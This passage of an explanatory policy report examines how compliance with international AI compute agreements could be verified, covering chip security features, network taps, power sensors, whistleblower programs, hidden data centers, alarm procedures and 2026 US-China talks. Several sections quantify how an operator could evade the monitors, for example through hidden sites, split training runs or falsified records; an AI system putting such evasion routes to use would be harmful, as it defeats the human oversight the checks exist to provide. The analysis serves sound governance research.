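Cotra writes that checking compliance would become almost trivial because outsiders could simply look, which is true of research that the operator shares. But published code doesn't show that the chips ran it, or that they ran nothing else, so the verifier would still need to count chips, record traffic and re-run samples. Users' conversations would also stay private under Plan A, so enforcing a rule against dangerous uses would still require a way to examine those conversations without exposing them.

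## Combining the measures: access, cost, alarms and readiness

Each measure described so far covers only part of the problem, so a verifier has to combine several of them into one judgement about the facility. Its reliability depends on what access the operator grants, which tools are ready, and what both sides do when an alarm goes off.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues sort the possible measures into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, once fully developed, could check that the declared work took place, that it obeyed the rule, that the known chips did nothing else, and that there are no hidden chips.

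| Layer | Source of the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records that the chips sign | The verifier may not trust the chips or their makers |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips | Tapping the fastest links requires redesigned equipment |
| Sensors and re-running | Power readings, compared with the declared work | Small violations fit within the margin of error |
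| Whistleblower programs | Employees who decide to report | The people involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Employees who give a violation away by accident | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Layers that check the same thing reinforce one another. Suppose three independent layers would detect false records with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30%. All three miss them with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the verifier has a 79% chance of detecting them. But the 79% doesn't help if the verifier has only a 30% chance of finding a second, hidden data center, because the operator will build one instead of falsifying records.

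The layers are not completely independent. Taps and sensors both send their data to a small set of trusted computers for analysis, so an operator that corrupted those computers could defeat both layers. The layers that rely on people also help protect the technical ones, because a state that planted a flaw in a chip would create witnesses. A hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that many people at a chip manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing design, because it needs several levels of approval.

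Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that operators could get around the three technical layers until the tools improve substantially. Mistakes in the chips would be the most expensive to fix. Replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Which agreements could be verified, and when

Harack and colleagues compared several kinds of agreement under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers can split training among many small data centers with little loss, that better algorithms quickly reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs, and that the rules also cover secret military work.

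| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources in a joint project | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips, or knowledge about risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centers compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

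The agreements that states could verify today depend little on knowing what a chip computed. For rules that do depend on it, Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers could design, build and install monitoring devices outside the AI chips in perhaps several months of focused work, while new security features inside the chips would take several years. The estimate of several months looks optimistic because the network taps and memory wipes described earlier were still at the prototype stage in 2026.

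Harack and colleagues also see a faster route for some facilities through the protected areas that leading AI chips already have. Baker and colleagues doubt that these would withstand attack by a state. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of this technology and the related hardware. The recap *AViD Workshop 2026* describes many verification methods as not yet ready to deploy at scale. The faster route is therefore mainly an option for domestic regulators.

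### One facility at three dates

The example facility has 100,000 H100-class chips and a power supply of about 100 megawatts. In this scenario, an agreement allows it to run approved models but forbids all training. The table shows what a verifier could achieve at three dates.

| | At once | After several months to two years | After a few years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | 90,000 chips off under seal, inspectors on site | All chips on, with limits on the links between pods and power sensors | The same, plus network taps and re-running of samples |
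| Access needed | Rooms, wiring plans and power switches | The inside of every server, network cabinets and recordings of permitted work | Stored requests, answers and weights, but only inside the auditing environment |
| Largest hidden training run in a month | 10^25 FLOP | 8 × 10^24 FLOP, if the sensors miss it | 9 × 10^23 FLOP, if the sensors miss it |
| Running an unapproved model | Undetected | Mostly undetected | Probably detected if over 0.1% of a day's records are false |
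| Disruption | 90% of output | About 0.6% of one month's computing, and slow loading of models | Up to about 2% of the hardware cost, plus storage and guards |

All these figures are estimates except the 90% of chips switched off, which is a choice. The dates come from Harack and colleagues and from Scher and Thiergart, and the 2% comes from Cankaya. The figures for training runs are calculations based on the chip speeds and slowdowns given earlier.

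On the first day, only a complete shutdown would reliably enforce the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as a last resort that still works when monitoring fails, because the operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, leaving 100,000 chips idle for a day costs $4.8 million. If 256 chips can earn $100,000 a day, as Cankaya estimates, the lost revenue is closer to $39 million.

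Leaving 10,000 chips on would preserve a tenth of the output. But inspectors could not tell whether those chips were serving customers, training a model or running a forbidden one. Inspectors could only ensure that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than nine months. Whistleblower programs and interviews could also begin at this stage, since they don't need new hardware.

Link limits would let the operator turn the other chips back on, one pod at a time, as engineers fitted the equipment. With 128 chips per pod, the facility has about 780 pods and would need about 1,560 limiters if each side supplied one per pod. It would also need 12,500 power probes, one for each eight-chip server. If each server were out of service for four hours, an illustrative assumption, the facility would lose 400,000 chip-hours.

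Even with a cap of one megabyte per second on each pod, an operator that used the best low-communication methods on all 100,000 chips might train only 13 times slower than normal. At that speed, it could still perform 8 × 10^24 FLOP in a month. The power sensors might detect a run that size, but they are much less likely to detect the data center generating practice attempts for a model being trained elsewhere.

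Taps and re-running would let the verifier confirm the declared work. If the ledger of chip-hours again left 8.1 million unexplained, the operator could have used them for a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. With the link limits still in place, the same chip-hours would yield only about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Neither measure alone would bring the figure that low. Re-running 3,000 requests a day would also enforce the list of approved models, but only for declared requests.

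Whether that is good enough depends on what the parties fear. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements with strict training caps, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A hidden run that used 9 × 10^23 FLOP every month would exceed the lowest cap in its second month but take over 90 years to reach the highest. A secret fine-tuning run that took 290 chip-hours would be far too small to notice at any of the three dates.

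### When an alarm goes off

To tell cheating from a malfunction, the verifier can start by repeating the check on different hardware, where random errors rarely recur. Baker and colleagues cite two studies that found memory error rates of up to 1 and up to 30 per billion device-hours. If each AI chip counts as one device, 100,000 chips would have about two errors a month at the higher rate, too few to explain repeated mismatches in a sample of a few thousand records.

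If the operator forgot to record a setting, the mismatches should appear in all work done with the same software and disappear once the operator supplies the setting. Mismatches that remain, and that occur only in certain pods or at certain hours, are more suspicious.

The verifier must also consider how rare cheating is. Suppose one of 100 inspected facilities cheats, and a check catches the cheater 95% of the time but wrongly flags 5% of honest facilities. On average, the check produces about one correct alarm and five false ones, so only 16% of alarms are real. If the verifier accuses an operator only when a second, independent check with the same error rates also raises an alarm, 78% of accusations are correct. The chance of catching the cheater falls from 95% to 90%. This works only if the two checks do not make the same mistakes. A software update that changed both the power readings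 and the rounding of results could set off both alarms at an honest facility.

Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe responses that the parties could agree on in advance.

1. The verifier asks for an explanation. Arms control agreements have often had a permanent commission of experts from both sides for this purpose.
2. The verifier concentrates on the suspicious pods, people or dates, with more samples and more interviews.
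3. The operator discloses more. Tests that normally return only "yes" or "no" return further details, and more people may read the records. The operator's own employees come first, since they may already know the material. In the most serious cases, the verifier's inspectors read the code.
4. The operator switches off some or all of its chips during the investigation.
5. The states that enforce the agreement impose part of a penalty, even though the evidence is incomplete.

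Without the last step, which may seem unfair, an operator could break the rule through a series of small violations, each too ambiguous to punish. Even the second step gives an honest operator a reason to keep good records, because a focused investigation is a nuisance.

A false accusation is most damaging from the third step on. A needless shutdown of the example facility would cost millions of dollars a day, but the operator could resume work afterwards, whereas it could not take back code that a rival's inspectors had read. A dishonest verifier could therefore raise false alarms to obtain secrets, which is a strong reason to set in advance how much evidence each step requires.

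### What employees know

Large AI projects involve many people who could report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, excluding most of the staff who build and maintain the data centers. The sampling formula given earlier also gives the chance that at least one person reports a violation. If each person who knows about it has a 2% chance of reporting it, someone would almost certainly do so if 287 people knew, but the chance would be only about one in three if 20 people knew. The 2% is only an illustration, and the formula assumes that people decide independently, when in fact fear of the same government could silence all of them.

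An employee who wants to report may be under surveillance, and a secure messaging app doesn't help if the employer has tampered with the computer or filmed the screen. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the operator regularly send relevant employees to a building the verifier controls. Every visit would be the same length, so a whistleblower would not stand out.

During the visit, the employee could read the parts of the operator's declaration that concern their own work and report anything wrong. An engineer who knows that a certain pod was busy in March could contradict a declaration that lists it as idle, even without knowing about the overall violation. A representative of each side would supervise the computer, but neither could see the screen. The verifier would take away only a hash, to confirm that the employee had read the same declaration the operator submitted elsewhere.

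Rewards might persuade more people to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission paid whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, and its rewards are 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the report, to discourage invented accusations. An agreement could also offer asylum to people who could not safely stay in their country.

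In interviews, the verifier hopes people will unintentionally reveal a violation, for example by contradicting each other. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

Harack and colleagues think evidence from people is too unreliable to support an agreement on its own, but useful as a parallel check that states can set up relatively quickly. This evidence may also weaken over time, because fewer people will need to know what a data center is doing as AI takes over more of the engineering. An agreement could require these AI systems to be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. The operator might remove that training, but would need a person to do it, and that person could become a whistleblower.

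### Sites that nobody declared

Even a perfect result for one facility does not show that its operator has no others. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how large a data center must be for outsiders to find it. A 10-megawatt site, with about 10,000 H100-class chips, usually has rows of cooling towers that look out of place beside such a small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container.

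These results apply to operators that are not trying to hide. If an operator is trying to hide, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they expect sites near the upper end to be difficult to conceal. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in a month, even if the verifier is watching the declared facility closely enough to notice a run a tenth that size.

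Investigators can also trace chips through sales. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to track because very few companies can make them. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

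An operator can also split a training run among several sites. Twenty sites with 500 chips each would have as much computing power as the hidden site above, but each would use only half a megawatt. Because Harack and colleagues assume that splitting a run has few drawbacks, they conclude that inspections must also cover small data centers. Baker and colleagues write that whistleblowers and chip tracking would still be useful even if no single site were large enough to attract attention.

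Network taps at the declared facility could reveal one form of training split between sites, because a facility that may run only approved models has no reason to receive unapproved weights or send out gradients. The taps would not reveal that a facility was generating text for another site to train on if that was its only role.

### Who could demand access

A national regulator can require access by law, but companies would still worry about leaks. Harack and colleagues suggest that the regulator build its auditing facility while industry and civil society groups observe, so that these groups could confirm that officials cannot read private data. Some companies already cooperate voluntarily. In a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, the UK's AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests inside protected areas of chips. California's frontier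 AI law relies on reports that developers publish, which is far less intrusive than putting a probe in every server.

A company that rents its computing also gives its cloud provider some access, because the provider runs the building and bills by the chip-hour. For rules that cover only training, Baker and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues, suggest that providers could report how much of a customer's computing went to training. Such a report would be quick to obtain and would not reveal the model, but it would be too coarse to show whether the model was on an approved list. A developer that owns its data centers has no outside provider to report on it, and a provider that depends on one large customer may prefer not to examine that customer's use closely.

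Neither arrangement would reassure another country, since a government might order its regulators and cloud companies to lie. A rival state has the strongest reason to look for violations and has intelligence agencies to help, but the operator has good reason to fear that the rival's inspectors will steal secrets. Baker and colleagues note that operators might trust an international body more, although it would take longer to set up and would have no spies of its own. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has often learned of violations from national governments. As a compromise, a national inspection office could hire citizens of neutral countries to conduct interviews.

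An agreement would also need a way to decide who was responsible for a violation. A cloud provider or host government can usually discover a violation sooner than a foreign inspector. Baker and colleagues reason that if both had a duty to report violations, failing to report one would suggest involvement in it.

### Where US-China talks stood in late 2026

The United States and China agreed at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries warn each other of AI incidents. The proposal left out controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

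Both governments announced an agreement later that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The governments scheduled the next exchange for November. Neither the dialogue nor the channel requires either country to let inspectors into a data center.

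In a joint US-China paper that the Safe AI Forum published on November 24, Shih and colleagues argue that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate. They discuss three approaches that could complement one another, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They stress that governments and companies still have to help identify arrangements that are practical and acceptable to both sides, and that the two countries need to develop the tools in a way that both can trust.

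The most ambitious proposals depend on much deeper access. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research. Verification is central to their plan because the parties do not trust each other. The engineering firm Amodo also believes verification is possible and points to the inspections that supported nuclear treaties, though it has a commercial interest because it is building some of the tools. On July 28, 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers also asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development.

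Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns, however, that distrust could undermine the talks, including worries about intentions, access, verification and relative advantage. Beijing announced the new dialogue as a formal result of the May summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. The former US officials whom Chow interviewed favor the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses, which Beijing could see as a reason to refuse inspections.

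The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends a more modest approach in which each country improves its own safety work and shares selected information with the other about new threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities. This would build contacts between experts without opening any data centers to inspectors, but neither side could check what the other's chips were doing.

Harack and colleagues accept that their optimistic forecast depends on political will, and suggest steps governments can take before they reach any agreement. One is to keep AI data centers away from secret military equipment, so that governments don't later have to choose between refusing inspectors and letting them near that equipment.
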